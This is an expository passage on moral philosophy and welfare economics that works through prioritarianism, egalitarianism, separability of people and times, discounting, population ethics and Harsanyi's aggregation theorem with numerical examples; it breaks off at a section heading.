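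When a prioritarian ranking has a value function of Debreu's form, a sum of one term per person, impartiality requires each term to be the same function of that person's wellbeing. The Pigou–Dalton condition makes this function grow more slowly as wellbeing rises. If the function is the square root, raising one person's wellbeing from 1 to 4 adds as much value as raising another's from 4 to 9. Leximin is also prioritarian but can't be represented by such a sum, so Broome defines prioritarianism by its ranking instead.

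Philosophers know prioritarianism mainly from Derek Parfit, although Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz had stated it in an economics textbook in 1980. Parfit (1997) discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who can either give one child a larger benefit or give a smaller benefit to another child who is worse off. A prioritarian can favour the worse-off child because of how badly that child's life is going, without comparing the two children.

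Broome's test concerns which distributions are better, but people can rank distributions the same way for different reasons. In *Equality versus priority*, Fleurbaey (2015) argues that someone can value both equality and separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may agree about every distribution. Such an egalitarian counts as a prioritarian under Broome's definition.

The case for separability is that the fate of unaffected people seems irrelevant. Suppose Cat lives on an island that nobody will ever visit. By the pairwise products, we would need to know whether she has more or less than 3.5 before we could decide how to help Ann and Bob. If every group is separable, we can evaluate a policy by looking only at the people it affects. (Harsanyi's theorem supports strong separability in a different way, from premises about risk.)

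Egalitarians can answer that inequality is a relation between people, so we can't judge how bad it is by looking at only some of them. Suppose everyone else has 4. Then giving Ann and Bob (4, 4) achieves perfect equality, and (1, 9) does not. If instead half of the others have 1 and half have 9, neither option achieves perfect equality, and the higher total of (1, 9) may matter more. Someone who judges (4, 4) better in the first society and (1, 9) better in the second has to reject strong separability.

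Egalitarians can still agree that the island is irrelevant. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) describe a "relational" egalitarian who objects only to inequality between people who trade with each other, belong to the same political community, or have some other morally significant relationship. On this view, the wellbeing of Ann's neighbours can matter even if the wellbeing of unreachable strangers does not.

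Gorman's result limits how far a relational egalitarian can judge communities separately. Suppose Ann and Bob share a town, and Bob and Cat share a workplace. If the distribution within each pair could be ranked without considering the third person, strong separability would follow and the view would no longer be egalitarian. So what is best for Ann and Bob must sometimes depend on Cat, even if Ann has never met her. That seems acceptable here, because a change in Bob's wellbeing alters the inequality between him and his colleague Cat.

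### Levelling down

Parfit's main argument for prioritarianism was the levelling-down objection. If we make the better-off worse off and benefit nobody, the distribution becomes more equal. Egalitarians seem committed to calling this better in one respect, which Parfit found implausible. He thought prioritarians avoided the problem because, on their view, nothing improves when no one gains.

Broome replies that the objection doesn't distinguish between the two views. Levelling down raises no term in either the sum of pairwise products or the sum of square roots. But under both views we can find a respect in which it improves the distribution, if we subtract a distribution's value from its total wellbeing and treat the difference as the badness of inequality.

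With the plain square-root formula, this subtraction gives (4, 4, 4) a badness of 6, even though there is no inequality. We can instead find the equal distribution that is as good as the unequal one and calculate how much less total wellbeing it contains. The table applies this method to levelling Bob down from 9 to 1.

| | (1, 9, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 11 | 3 |
| Sum of pairwise products | 19 | 3 |
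| Sum of square roots | 5 | 3 |
| Loss from inequality, pairwise products | 3.45 | 0 |
| Loss from inequality, square roots | 2.67 | 0 |

Both views rank the levelled-down distribution lower, and on both it no longer suffers a loss from inequality.

Parfit would say that prioritarians regard less inequality as only instrumentally better, because they care about helping the worse-off, which happens to make people more equal. Broome answers that the badness of inequality is a mathematically necessary feature of the square-root formula, just as being the square of three is a feature of nine, and not a causal consequence of it.

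Parfit could reply that a necessary feature of a ranking need not be among the reasons for it. A prioritarian's reason for helping Ann is that she has only 1, and that reason would remain if she were the only person alive. This distinguishes the two outlooks but does not help us choose between their rankings. An egalitarian can also accept Parfit's description and deny that levelling down can be better in one respect only if it is good for someone. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, defends egalitarianism against the levelling-down objection and argues that prioritarianism is no substitute for it.

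### When the number of people changes

With a fixed population, average wellbeing and total wellbeing rank distributions in the same order, so both rankings are strongly separable. The two rankings can differ when the number of people can change. Suppose Dan would have a wellbeing of 5. If ten people already have 10 each, adding him lowers the average to about 9.5. If they have 2 each, adding him raises it to about 2.3. Average utilitarianism therefore makes the value of adding Dan depend on the wellbeing of people his existence would not affect.

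Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit made it famous with his version, in which whether it is good to have a child should not depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Averaging can also favour adding a person whose life is bad over adding people whose lives are good. Tarsney and colleagues again start with ten people at 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5.

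The philosopher Kalle Grill tries to keep the welfare of ancient Egyptians from affecting later choices by averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues object that an ancient Mesoamerican would still have to consider her Egyptian contemporaries, whom she could never reach. They also show that Grill's view can favour making everyone worse off. Suppose one person with a welfare of 11 is born in the later period, and two people with 21 and 31 are born in the earlier one. The averages are 11 and 26, for a total of 37. If the person with 21 is born in the later period instead, and all three lose one unit, the averages become 15 and 30, for a total of 45.

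If we extend separability to changes in population, the value of adding a person cannot depend on who else exists. Together with impartiality, completeness, continuity and the principle that benefiting people is an improvement, this gives a value function of the form

[g(w₁) − g(c)] + [g(w₂) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)],

where g increases with wellbeing and c is a "critical level". A person above c adds value and a person below it subtracts value. Total utilitarianism sets g(w) = w and c = 0. Critical-level utilitarianism uses the same g but allows c to be higher, and a prioritarian version uses a g that grows more slowly at higher levels.

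The difference between average and critical-level views shrinks in a large population. If *N* people with an average wellbeing of *a* already exist, adding *n* people changes the average by

[(w₁ − a) + … + (wₙ − a)] / (N + n).

When *N* is enormous, the denominator hardly depends on how many people we add, so the average view ranks the additions almost as a critical-level view with c = *a* would. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) prove similar results for a wide range of views, including that various egalitarian theories converge to prioritarianism. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real population unaffected by our choices may be large enough for these results to matter in practice. But this convergence doesn't answer the objection about the Egyptians, because their wellbeing still helps to determine *a*.

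### The neutral level

Broome's "neutral level", c in the formula above, is the level of wellbeing at which adding a person is neither better nor worse. It need not be the level at which a life is neutral for the person who lives it. A life at 1 could be worth living and still be below a neutral level of 2. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga also emphasise this distinction in *The structure of critical sets*.

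Many people find it hard to believe in a single neutral level. Broome himself describes the intuition that adding a person is very often neutral, and at more than one level of wellbeing, in a passage that Rabinowicz takes as his starting point in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*. Parents may think a child's happiness matters greatly if the child exists, without thinking that the prospect of that happiness makes the world better and gives them a reason to have the child.

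If "neutral" means that the outcomes with and without the extra person are equally good, there can't be two neutral levels. Suppose adding Dan at 3 and adding him at 5 were each exactly as good as not adding him. By transitivity, adding him at 3 and adding him at 5 would be equally good. But having 5 is better for Dan and the same for everyone else, so by the principle of personal good, adding him at 5 is better.

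One can preserve the intuition by giving up completeness. Suppose every critical level from 0 to 6 is acceptable, and one outcome is better than another only if it is better on some of these levels and worse on none. Adding Dan at 3 then changes the total by between +3 and −3, depending on the critical level, so the outcomes with and without him are unranked. This view is still separable, and it makes a wide range of levels neutral in a weaker sense.

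The weaker neutrality has a drawback when an addition comes with a loss. If Dan's birth also reduces Ann's wellbeing by 2, the overall change ranges from +1 to −5, so the result is not worse than before. Yet Ann's loss alone would have made things worse, and adding Dan was supposed to make no difference. With a single neutral level of 3, Dan would contribute nothing and the loss of 2 would count in full.

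## Is the good of a life the sum of the good at each of its times?

So far, a single number has represented each person's wellbeing over her whole life. But Ann also fares well or badly at particular times, and it is natural to think her number is the total of how well she fares at each time. Economists often assume this about a lifetime of consumption, as Adler (2025) notes in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*. Health researchers do the same with "quality-adjusted life years", which add up the quality of a person's health in each period.

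Broome's principle of temporal good, the counterpart for times of the principle of personal good, is weaker than this. Under it, two lives of the same length are equally good for Ann if they are equally good for her at every time, and one is better for her than the other if it is better for her at some time and at least as good at every other time.

The principle does not imply that the good of a life is the sum of the good at each of its times. Suppose Ann's life has three periods, and its value is her total wellbeing minus half of every drop from one period to the next.

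| First two periods | Value if the third period is 0 | Value if the third period is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 3, 8 | 7 | 21 |

Raising Ann's wellbeing in any one period makes her life better, so the temporal principle holds. But which start is better depends on how her life ends, so the first two periods are not separable from the third. As with people, the good of a life is the sum of the good at each time only if every group of times is separable.

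### The shape of a life

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. We can imagine that every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life better.

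Velleman doubts that people who judge this way are imagining higher highs and lower lows in adulthood than in childhood, which would make the totals unequal. When people explain their judgement, they tend to say simply that it is better for a life to improve. He adds that if wellbeing were additive, a happy childhood would be like money in the bank, and would limit how badly the life could turn out. Readers of a biography do not think this after the first few chapters. A defender of addition could accept the comparison, since fifteen happy years are a good that no later disaster removes.

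Addition can also accommodate a preference for improvement if later times have more weight. Suppose wellbeing in the second half of life counts one and a half times as much. A life with wellbeing of 2 in the first half and 8 in the second is then worth 14, while a life with the reverse is worth 11. The philosopher Michael Slote suggested that people give more weight to goods that come late in life. But Velleman thinks timing alone matters little. A politician who knew only that he would have ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, would probably not care which. He would care much more if he learned that the later success would reward a long struggle and the earlier one would precede a sudden decline.

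Another of Velleman's examples raises a stronger objection. In one life, a person has ten unhappy years of marriage, divorces, and immediately remarries happily. In the other, the same ten unhappy years lead to happiness in the first marriage. At each time, the person is equally well off in both lives, yet Velleman thinks the second life may be better because the bad years were not wasted. If he is right, the temporal principle itself is false. No formula that calculates the good of a life from wellbeing at each time could be correct, however it weights the times or penalises decline, because both lives have the same levels of wellbeing in the same order.

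### Can the shape count as a good at particular times?

One reply is that the two lives are not equally good at every time. If achievement is part of wellbeing, winning an election after years of effort may be better for the politician on that day than winning a lottery, even if he enjoys both equally. Similarly, someone whose first marriage recovers may have a good on every day of the happy years that the remarried person lacks, namely a relationship that has survived hard times. On this view, the shape of a life contributes to wellbeing at particular times, so the temporal principle still holds.

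Velleman denies that later success could make the earlier years better in themselves. We say that a happy adulthood made up for a deprived childhood, but not that the childhood wasn't so bad after all. The reply is therefore more plausible if it places the extra good in the later years. He would still say that the remarried person is just as well off from day to day.

In *The value of living longer*, Broome calls this kind of move "dispersing" a value, and thinks it needs a justification. If biodiversity is valuable, a theorist could divide its value into arbitrary shares and call each share part of somebody's wellbeing. But unless she can show that biodiversity benefits those people, she has to know the total before she can calculate the shares, so adding them up is pointless. The same applies to the shape of a life. An achievement is a recognisable good with a date, and we can judge how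 much it is worth to the politician when he has it. But if we can find the extra good in the mended marriage only by first deciding which life is better as a whole, we have no independent reason to think the good of a life is a sum.

Broome later examined these questions at length in his book *Weighing Lives*. According to Adler, Broome acknowledged in the book that the value of a life may depend on more than the pattern of wellbeing at each time, but set that possibility aside. Broome found no solid basis for adding wellbeing across times, though he used addition as a working assumption. Adler is more sceptical, and doubts that people have definite levels of wellbeing at each moment that would make even the temporal principle true.

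### Equal moments and equal lives

Unlike the temporal principle, which is about one person's life, separability of times in Broome's sense is about general betterness. It means that we can value how everyone fares at each time without looking at any other time, and that these values together determine how good the whole distribution is. This is weaker than strong separability, but it still poses a problem for egalitarians.

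Suppose Ann and Bob both live through two periods. Each distribution contains 20 units of wellbeing.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Whole lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 | Ann 10, Bob 10 |
| Z | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 20, Bob 0 |

At time 1, X and Z are identical. At time 2, one person has 10 and the other has 0 in both, and if we judge impartially, it doesn't matter who has the 10. So X and Z are equally good at each time, and if times are separable, they are equally good overall. But X gives Ann and Bob equally good lives, while Z gives everything to Ann. Anyone who thinks X is better because the lives are more equal must reject either separability of times or impartiality at each time. Impartiality is hard to reject here, because the only reason to care who has the 10 at time 2 is what happened at time 1.

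Broome's *Population, separability, and discounting* gives a more familiar version of the case. In one society, half the people live at level 1 all their lives and the other half at level 2. In another, everyone lives at level 1 when young and at level 2 when old. A visitor in any year would find half the people at each level in either society, so she couldn't tell which one had the unequal lives.

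A utilitarian who simply adds up wellbeing accepts this result. A prioritarian has to decide whether priority goes to people whose lives are worse or to people who are worse off at a given time. If we add the square roots of each person's lifetime total, X scores 6.3 and Z scores 4.5. If we add the square roots of each person's wellbeing at each time, both score 6.3.

Giving priority at each time can also make everyone's life worse. Suppose Ann and Bob could each have either 0 in one period and 20 in the next, or 9 in both. If we take the square root of each person's good in each period and add the results, the first option scores about 4.5 per person and the second scores 6. But if the good of a life is the total, Ann and Bob are each better off with 20 than with 18, so this ranking violates the principle of personal good. Adler makes the same point with different numbers, and prefers to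 apply priority to whole lives.

### Living longer

Separability of times also conflicts with most people's view that it is better for people to live longer. Broome imagines a country where two people are alive at every time, always at the same level of wellbeing. In one version of its history, people live twice as long as in the other, so half as many people ever live. The two histories are identical at every time, so separability implies that they are equally good. Broome calls someone who accepts this implication a "separatist". A separatist thinks nothing would be lost if Ann died and a new person with the same wellbeing immediately took her place.

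We could try to disperse the value of a long life across times by adding each person's lifespan to her wellbeing at every time. Broome shows that this fails when lifespans differ. Suppose the population is always two. In one case, everyone lives for two years. In the other, one of the two people alive at any time lives for three years in total and the other for one. The lifespans of the people alive at any time add up to four in both cases, but every twelve years of life are divided among six people in the first case and eight in the second. The yearly totals don't reflect this difference because people who live longer are counted in more of them.

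In his later talk, Broome offers a better method. If the neutral level for a whole life is positive, we can subtract it once for each person, when she comes into existence. Longer lives then mean fewer subtractions for the same total wellbeing. This makes longevity valuable and keeps times separable, but it requires a controversial view about the value of creating people. The method does not help with X and Z, because both contain the same two people for the same two periods.

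### If both people and times are separable

Suppose general betterness is separable between lives as well as between times. Lives and times overlap, so under the conditions of Gorman's and Debreu's theorems, general good is a sum with one term for each person at each time. If we are also impartial between people and between times, and one rule applies to every term, the value of a distribution is

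v(Ann at 1) + v(Ann at 2) + v(Bob at 1) + v(Bob at 2),

and so on for any number of people and times. Nothing in this sum records which terms belong to the same life. X and Z both contain two terms for a level of 10 and two for a level of 0, so they must have the same value.

The simplest version, which Broome calls "complete utilitarianism", adds up all the wellbeing. A more egalitarian version could instead add up the square roots of each person's wellbeing at each time. But if people are separable because general good depends on how good each life is for the person living it, the square roots must also describe what is good for each person. Having 9 in both periods would then be better *for Ann* than having 0 and then 20, even though the total is smaller. So if we give priority to whoever is worse off at a time, we must also hold that an even life is better for the person who lives it.

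In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society as though it were a single person. Ann may sensibly endure a painful treatment now to be healthier next year, because she will enjoy the benefit. If Bob endures the pain and Ann gets the benefit, nothing compensates Bob. Rawls would say it matters a great deal whether the 10 units at time 2 go to Ann or to Bob.

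Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the unity of a life is less deep than this objection assumes. A chain of memories, intentions and other psychological links connects Ann at seven with Ann at seventy, and these links weaken over time. A benefit at seventy may therefore compensate the seven-year-old less than we suppose. On this view, the boundary between two lives is more like the boundaries between distant parts of one life, and Parfit thought this somewhat supported caring less about how the good is distributed between people.

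Broome (1991), in *Utilitarian metaphysics?*, concludes instead that if whole people are not the units that matter, we can still care about distribution between the units that do, such as stages of a person's life. Suppose Ann and Bob each had 5 in both periods. The total would again be 20, so a complete utilitarian would find this as good as X. Someone who cares about distribution between stages would find it better, but would still rank X and Z as equally good, since they contain the same stages.

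Parfit's argument does not by itself justify ignoring the boundaries between lives. Even if Ann's links to her distant past are weak, her links to last year may still be stronger than her links to Bob. Broome describes separatism as an extreme version of Parfit's view and rejects it as implausible.

### Does later good count for less?

A sum over times can give later times less weight. Such discounting presupposes that each time has a value to discount, so, as Broome points out, the question of separability comes first.

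Most of the discounting in economics applies to goods, such as food and bicycles, and uses a formula named after Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If g is 2% and η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% even when ρ is zero, because people will be richer later and an extra bicycle will benefit them less. The philosophical dispute is about ρ, the "pure" rate, which discounts wellbeing itself. If ρ is 3% a year, a unit of wellbeing a century from now counts about a nineteenth as much as a unit today.

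Henry Sidgwick held that a smaller present good should not be preferred to a greater future good, and Ramsey thought pure discounting indefensible. Some reasons people give for discounting are compatible with both views. The future is uncertain, and humanity may not survive to enjoy it, but we can account for this in the probabilities. A parent may also owe more to her own children than to people in the distant future, which may affect what she ought to do without making the distant people's good any smaller.

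In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a different kind of argument. His axioms concern preferences over consumption that continues forever, but we can apply the additive version of his argument to the good of an endless series of generations. It has three steps.

- Strong separability makes the value of a series a sum, with a separate term for each generation.
- "Stationarity" says that if two series begin with the same generation, removing that generation and moving all the others one place forward doesn't change which series is better. The terms for later generations must therefore rank things just as the terms for earlier ones do, which means that each is a fixed multiple β of the one before. The value of the series is v(g₁) + βv(g₂) + β²v(g₃) + …
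- Continuity makes β less than 1. Start with a series in which everyone has 0. Giving the first generation 1 makes it better, so by continuity it must also be better than a series in which everyone has some tiny amount instead. But if β were 1 or more, the tiny amounts for enough generations would add up to more than any gain to the first.

The conclusion that later good matters less comes from applying continuity to an endless future, and is not itself a premise of the argument. If the future is finite, β can be 1 and the other axioms can still hold.

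Giving up stationarity or separability would not be enough to treat all generations equally. Suppose we require only that swapping the wellbeing of two generations makes no difference, and that benefiting one generation without harming another is an improvement. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) discusses a theorem by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra, which shows that no function assigning numbers to endless series can meet both requirements. Some rankings do meet both, so here, as with leximin, a ranking can exist without a value function. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) instead compares long-run averages. An average treats generations equally, but it does not change when a single generation benefits.

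Discounting also conflicts with the principle of personal good, a problem Broome considers in *Separability of Lives*. Suppose Ann could have wellbeing of 10 now and 0 later, or 0 now and 11 later, and nobody else is affected. If the good of her life is the plain total, the second option is better for her. But if later wellbeing counts for only 80% in general good, the second option is worth 8.8 and is worse overall. We could avoid the conflict by discounting within Ann's life, but then a declining life would be better for her than an improving one with the same total, the opposite of Velleman's judgement. We could also discount whole lives by date of birth, which respects the principle but makes a person's life count for less just because she was born later.

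### From times to risk

Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, uses the temporal principle to support Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that a prospect is as good for a person as her expected wellbeing in it. The argument requires the principle to apply to prospects as well as to lives that are certain.

We can use Ann's knee to show how the two are connected. Suppose that in any year, a stiff knee is as good for her as a 70% chance of a sound knee and a 30% chance of a painful one. Here are three prospects for her next ten years.

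| Prospect | In each year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | Stiff for certain | Ten stiff years |
| Mixture | 70% sound, 30% pain | Seven sound years and three painful ones, in random order |
| Gamble | 70% sound, 30% pain | 70% chance of ten sound years, 30% chance of ten painful ones |

The three prospects are equally good for Ann in each year, so by the temporal principle they are equally good for her overall. If the order of the years doesn't matter, ten stiff years are exactly as good as seven sound years and three painful ones. The figure of 0.7 came from comparing risks within a year, but we can also use it to trade one year against another.

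The mixture and the gamble are equally good as well. If a sound year counts as 1 and a painful year as 0, the mixture gives Ann 7 for certain, and the gamble gives her 10 or 0 with an average of 7. So if the good of these years is the total of the good in each, risk to that total is neither good nor bad in itself, as Bernoulli's hypothesis claims. Broome connects this with Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns people instead of times. If the same utilities determine how good weighs across chances, times and people, he thinks we have reason to treat them as measuring amounts of good. (There are other arguments for and against that conclusion.)

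Someone who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis will probably say that the gamble is worse, because it could leave Ann in pain for a decade, while the mixture limits the pain to three years. They must then deny that prospects which are equally good for Ann in every year are equally good for her overall. They can still accept the temporal principle for lives that are certain, but that version doesn't apply to this comparison, because it doesn't specify how chances in different years combine.

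## What does Harsanyi's theorem show about general and individual good?

The principle of personal good, like the principle of temporal good, is much stronger when it covers prospects as well as outcomes that are certain. Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment, which it can give to Ann, give to Bob, or split between them. Assume it would decide fairly in every case, so Diamond's objection does not arise. For each patient, the utility of the full course is 1, of no treatment 0, and of half a course 0.4.

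| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: all to Ann | 1 | 0 |
| *b*: all to Bob | 0 | 1 |
| *c*: half each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between *a* and *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who dislikes inequality may think *c* is better than both *a* and *b*. Independence then implies that *c* is better than the coin toss, because the toss gives a worse outcome than *c* on both heads and tails. But the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for Ann, so it is better for her than *c*. It is also better for Bob, so it is better overall by the principle of personal good. So *c* cannot be better than both *a* and *b*.

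Premises about risk restrict how we can rank *a*, *b* and *c*, even though none of them involves uncertainty. The restriction depends on the value 0.4, which means half a course is as good for each patient as a 40% chance of the full course. If half a course were as good as a 60% chance of the full course, splitting the treatment would be better for both patients than the toss, and there would be no conflict.

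### The premises and the conclusion

Harsanyi's theorem turns this kind of reasoning into a general result. In Broome's version, it has three premises:

- Each person's individual betterness relation satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- General betterness also satisfies them.
- The principle of personal good is true. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good, and if one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, it is better.

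By the first two premises, there is an expectational utility function for each person, u₁, …, uₙ, and another for general betterness, V. The theorem says that these functions are related by

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + k,

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are positive. The constant k makes no difference to any comparison.

In the hospital's case, *a* has a general utility of w_A, *b* has w_B, and *c* has 0.4w_A + 0.4w_B, leaving out the constant. For *c* to be better than *a*, Bob's weight must be more than 1.5 times Ann's, and for *c* to be better than *b*, Ann's must be more than 1.5 times Bob's. No positive weights meet both conditions.

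### Why general utility is a sum

To prove the theorem for two people, we first assign a utility of 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best, and set V to 0 when both people have their worst outcomes.

General utility can depend only on the two individual utilities. If two prospects have the same utility for Ann and the same utility for Bob, they are equally good for each of them, and so equally good overall. We can therefore write V as W(x, y), where x is Ann's utility and y is Bob's.

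Ann's utility, Bob's utility and general utility are all expectational, so an even chance of two prospects has a utility halfway between theirs on each of the three functions. W's value at the midpoint between two pairs of individual utilities is therefore the average of its values at those pairs. The same holds for other probabilities, with the averages weighted accordingly. A function with this property is called affine, and it is always a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

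Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the sum comes from by comparing two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | Ann x, Bob y | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Toss 2 | Ann x, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob y |

Both tosses give Ann an even chance of x or 0, and Bob an even chance of y or 0. They are equally good for each person, so they are equally good overall:

½W(x, y) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y).

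Since W(0, 0) is 0, it follows that W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y).

Now consider W(x, 0). A utility of x is as good for Ann as a chance x of her best outcome and otherwise her worst, and Bob has his worst outcome either way. So by the principle of personal good, W(x, 0) is x times W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, y) is y times W(0, 1). Putting these together,

W(x, y) = x · W(1, 0) + y · W(0, 1).

The two weights are W(1, 0) and W(0, 1). They must be positive, because giving one person her best outcome instead of her worst, without affecting the other person, makes things better. The same reasoning extends to any number of people.

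The addition comes mainly from the way expected utility theory averages over chances. The principle of personal good then lets us replace a benefit that Ann and Bob receive together with benefits that they receive separately, at the same odds. (Someone who cares about the final distribution may deny that the two tosses are equally good.)

### Gaps in the proof

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led to various later proofs. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi had relied on the unstated assumption that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another. The proof above also uses this assumption, since it needs Ann to have her best outcome while Bob has his worst. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless, because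 ethical theory can consider cases that are merely logically possible.

Other proofs do without the assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. Suppose every prospect has the same utility for Ann as for Bob. If V is equal to u_A, it is also equal to ½u_A + ½u_B, and even to 2u_A − u_B. The weights are unique if, for each person, there are two prospects that differ in value only for her.

The signs of the weights depend on the second half of the principle of personal good. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the first half, which concerns prospects that are equally good for everyone. V = u_A − u_B satisfies that half because V cannot change unless u_A or u_B changes. But under V, every benefit to Bob makes a prospect worse.

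### What do the weights mean?

The theorem does not determine how much each person should count. Suppose V = 2u_A + 3u_B, with both individual scales running from 0 to 1. If we measure Ann's utility from 0 to 100 instead, her weight must fall to 0.02 to keep the ranking the same. We could also multiply Ann's original scale by 2 and Bob's by 3, which would make V an unweighted sum. Since we can always choose scales that make general utility the sum of individual utilities, describing it as that sum does not imply that Ann and Bob count equally.

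Once we have fixed the scales, different weights imply different judgments about what is better. If both scales run from no treatment to a full course, weights of 2 for Ann and 3 for Bob imply that treating Ann is as good as a two-thirds chance of treating Bob. Someone could accept all three premises and still think that treating Ann is as good as treating Bob with certainty.

One way to set the weights is to give everyone a scale from 0 for the worst outcome possible for them to 1 for the best, and then weight everyone equally. Economists call this "relative utilitarianism". But if the worst that could happen to Bob is hay fever and the worst that could happen to Ann is agony, curing his hay fever could count as much as ending her agony. Using the best and worst possible lives as the end points makes such results less likely, but it still assumes that the gap between them matters equally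 for everyone.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead use a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Let p and q be two levels. By impartiality, it is just as good for Ann to have p and Bob q as for Ann to have q and Bob p. If we have already built the weights into the individual scales,

u_A(p) + u_B(q) = u_A(q) + u_B(p),

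and therefore

u_B(q) − u_B(p) = u_A(q) − u_A(p).

Moving Bob from p to q adds as much general utility as moving Ann from p to q. The two people have the same utility function of wellbeing, apart from a constant that never affects a comparison. This result requires us to compare levels of wellbeing between people, but not to say how much better one level is than another.

It follows that the same gambles with wellbeing are worth taking for everyone. If an even chance of level 2 or level 10 is exactly as good for Ann as level 5 for certain, the same is true for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that everyone has the same attitude to risk. This claim is easier to believe about betterness than about preference, because Bob may like gambling more than Ann does without gambles being any better for him. But a preferencist has to explain why everyone would have the same informed preferences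 about these gambles.

### Does the theorem compare one person's good with another's?

Broome argued in 1987 that the theorem assumes we can compare Ann's good with Bob's. If general betterness is complete, it already ranks treating Ann against treating Bob, and that seems to require weighing her gain against his. Jeffrey had thought that the comparisons follow from the theorem. If we start with a general ranking we judge fair, we can use its weights to compare a gain on Ann's scale with a gain on Bob's.

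Nebel rejects both views. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that he agrees with Harsanyi that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons between people. They support this view with their own proof, in which weights convert each person's utilities into amounts of general utility, which are then added. Similarly, a shop can add the price of three metres of cloth to the price of two kilos of flour without assuming that a metre is more or less than a kilo.

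Nebel's view fits the premises as stated, since none of them includes such a comparison. If Ann's weight is twice Bob's, she may benefit twice as much from the treatment. Or they may benefit equally and Ann may have a stronger claim, perhaps because the hospital caused her injury. We cannot tell from the general ranking alone which explanation is right, so Jeffrey's method works only if we already know that nothing except the size of the benefit affects the weights.

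Harsanyi thought the theorem would matter even if there were no facts about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's. In decision theory, a rational person must act as though she assigned probabilities to events, even when she has too little information to assign them objectively. Harsanyi thought that someone whose moral judgements satisfy his premises must likewise act as though she made quantitative comparisons of people's wellbeing.

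### Risk and inequality

With impartiality added, the theorem connects the question of how bad it is for a person to face a risk with the seemingly separate question of how bad it is for people to be unequal.

Suppose an even chance of level 16 or level 0 is exactly as good for any person as level 4 for certain. Suppose also that a coin toss decides between (16, 0) and (0, 16), where the first number is Ann's level.

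- The toss gives Ann and Bob each an even chance of 16 or 0. It is therefore as good for each of them as having 4 for certain, so by the principle of personal good it is exactly as good as (4, 4).
- By impartiality, (16, 0) and (0, 16) are equally good, so by independence the toss is exactly as good as either of them.

So (16, 0) is as good as (4, 4). The same level of wellbeing makes up for both the risk to one person and the inequality between two people. The table shows this for three possible utility functions of wellbeing.

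| Utility of level w | Certain level as good for Ann as an even chance of 16 or 0 | Equal level for both as good as (16, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| w | 8 | 8 |
| √w | 4 | 4 |
| ⁴√w | 1 | 1 |

The two columns always agree, whatever the function. If utility rises in proportion to wellbeing, risk to wellbeing is neither good nor bad in itself, and only the total matters in a distribution. If utility rises more slowly at higher levels, it is better to be cautious with a person's wellbeing, and the ranking of distributions is prioritarian. The theorem does not tell us which function is correct. (That also depends on whether we can measure amounts of wellbeing at all.)

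Many people want to treat the two questions differently. Someone might think that an even chance of 16 or 0 is as good for Ann as 8 for certain, but that (16, 0) is only as good as (4, 4). Their reason might be that Ann can reasonably take a chance with her own life, while nobody compensates Bob for having less than she does. This view leads back to the conflict in the hospital, because the toss between (16, 0) and (0, 16) is better for both people than (5, 5), yet (5, 5) is better than either distribution the toss could produce. Anyone more averse to inequality than to risk has to reject one of the premises, and many reject the principle of personal good for uncertain prospects.

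Harsanyi had already connected risk with distribution in 1953, using an impartial observer who satisfies the axioms and has an equal chance of being anyone. When she imagines taking Ann's place, with Ann's tastes and other traits, she ranks prospects as Ann's utility function does. If Ann has utility x and Bob has y, the observer faces an even chance of being Ann with x or Bob with y, so she converts both utilities to her own scale and values the distribution at their average. To convert them, she has to decide how being Ann in her best outcome compares with being Bob in his, which serves the same purpose as setting the weights. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, one prospect is better than another exactly when the observer would prefer it. The argument therefore identifies goodness with a kind of rational preference, which the version of the theorem for betterness does not do. John Rawls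 later reached a different conclusion using a similar observer who could not use probabilities and had to choose by the worst possible outcome.

### Addition without independence

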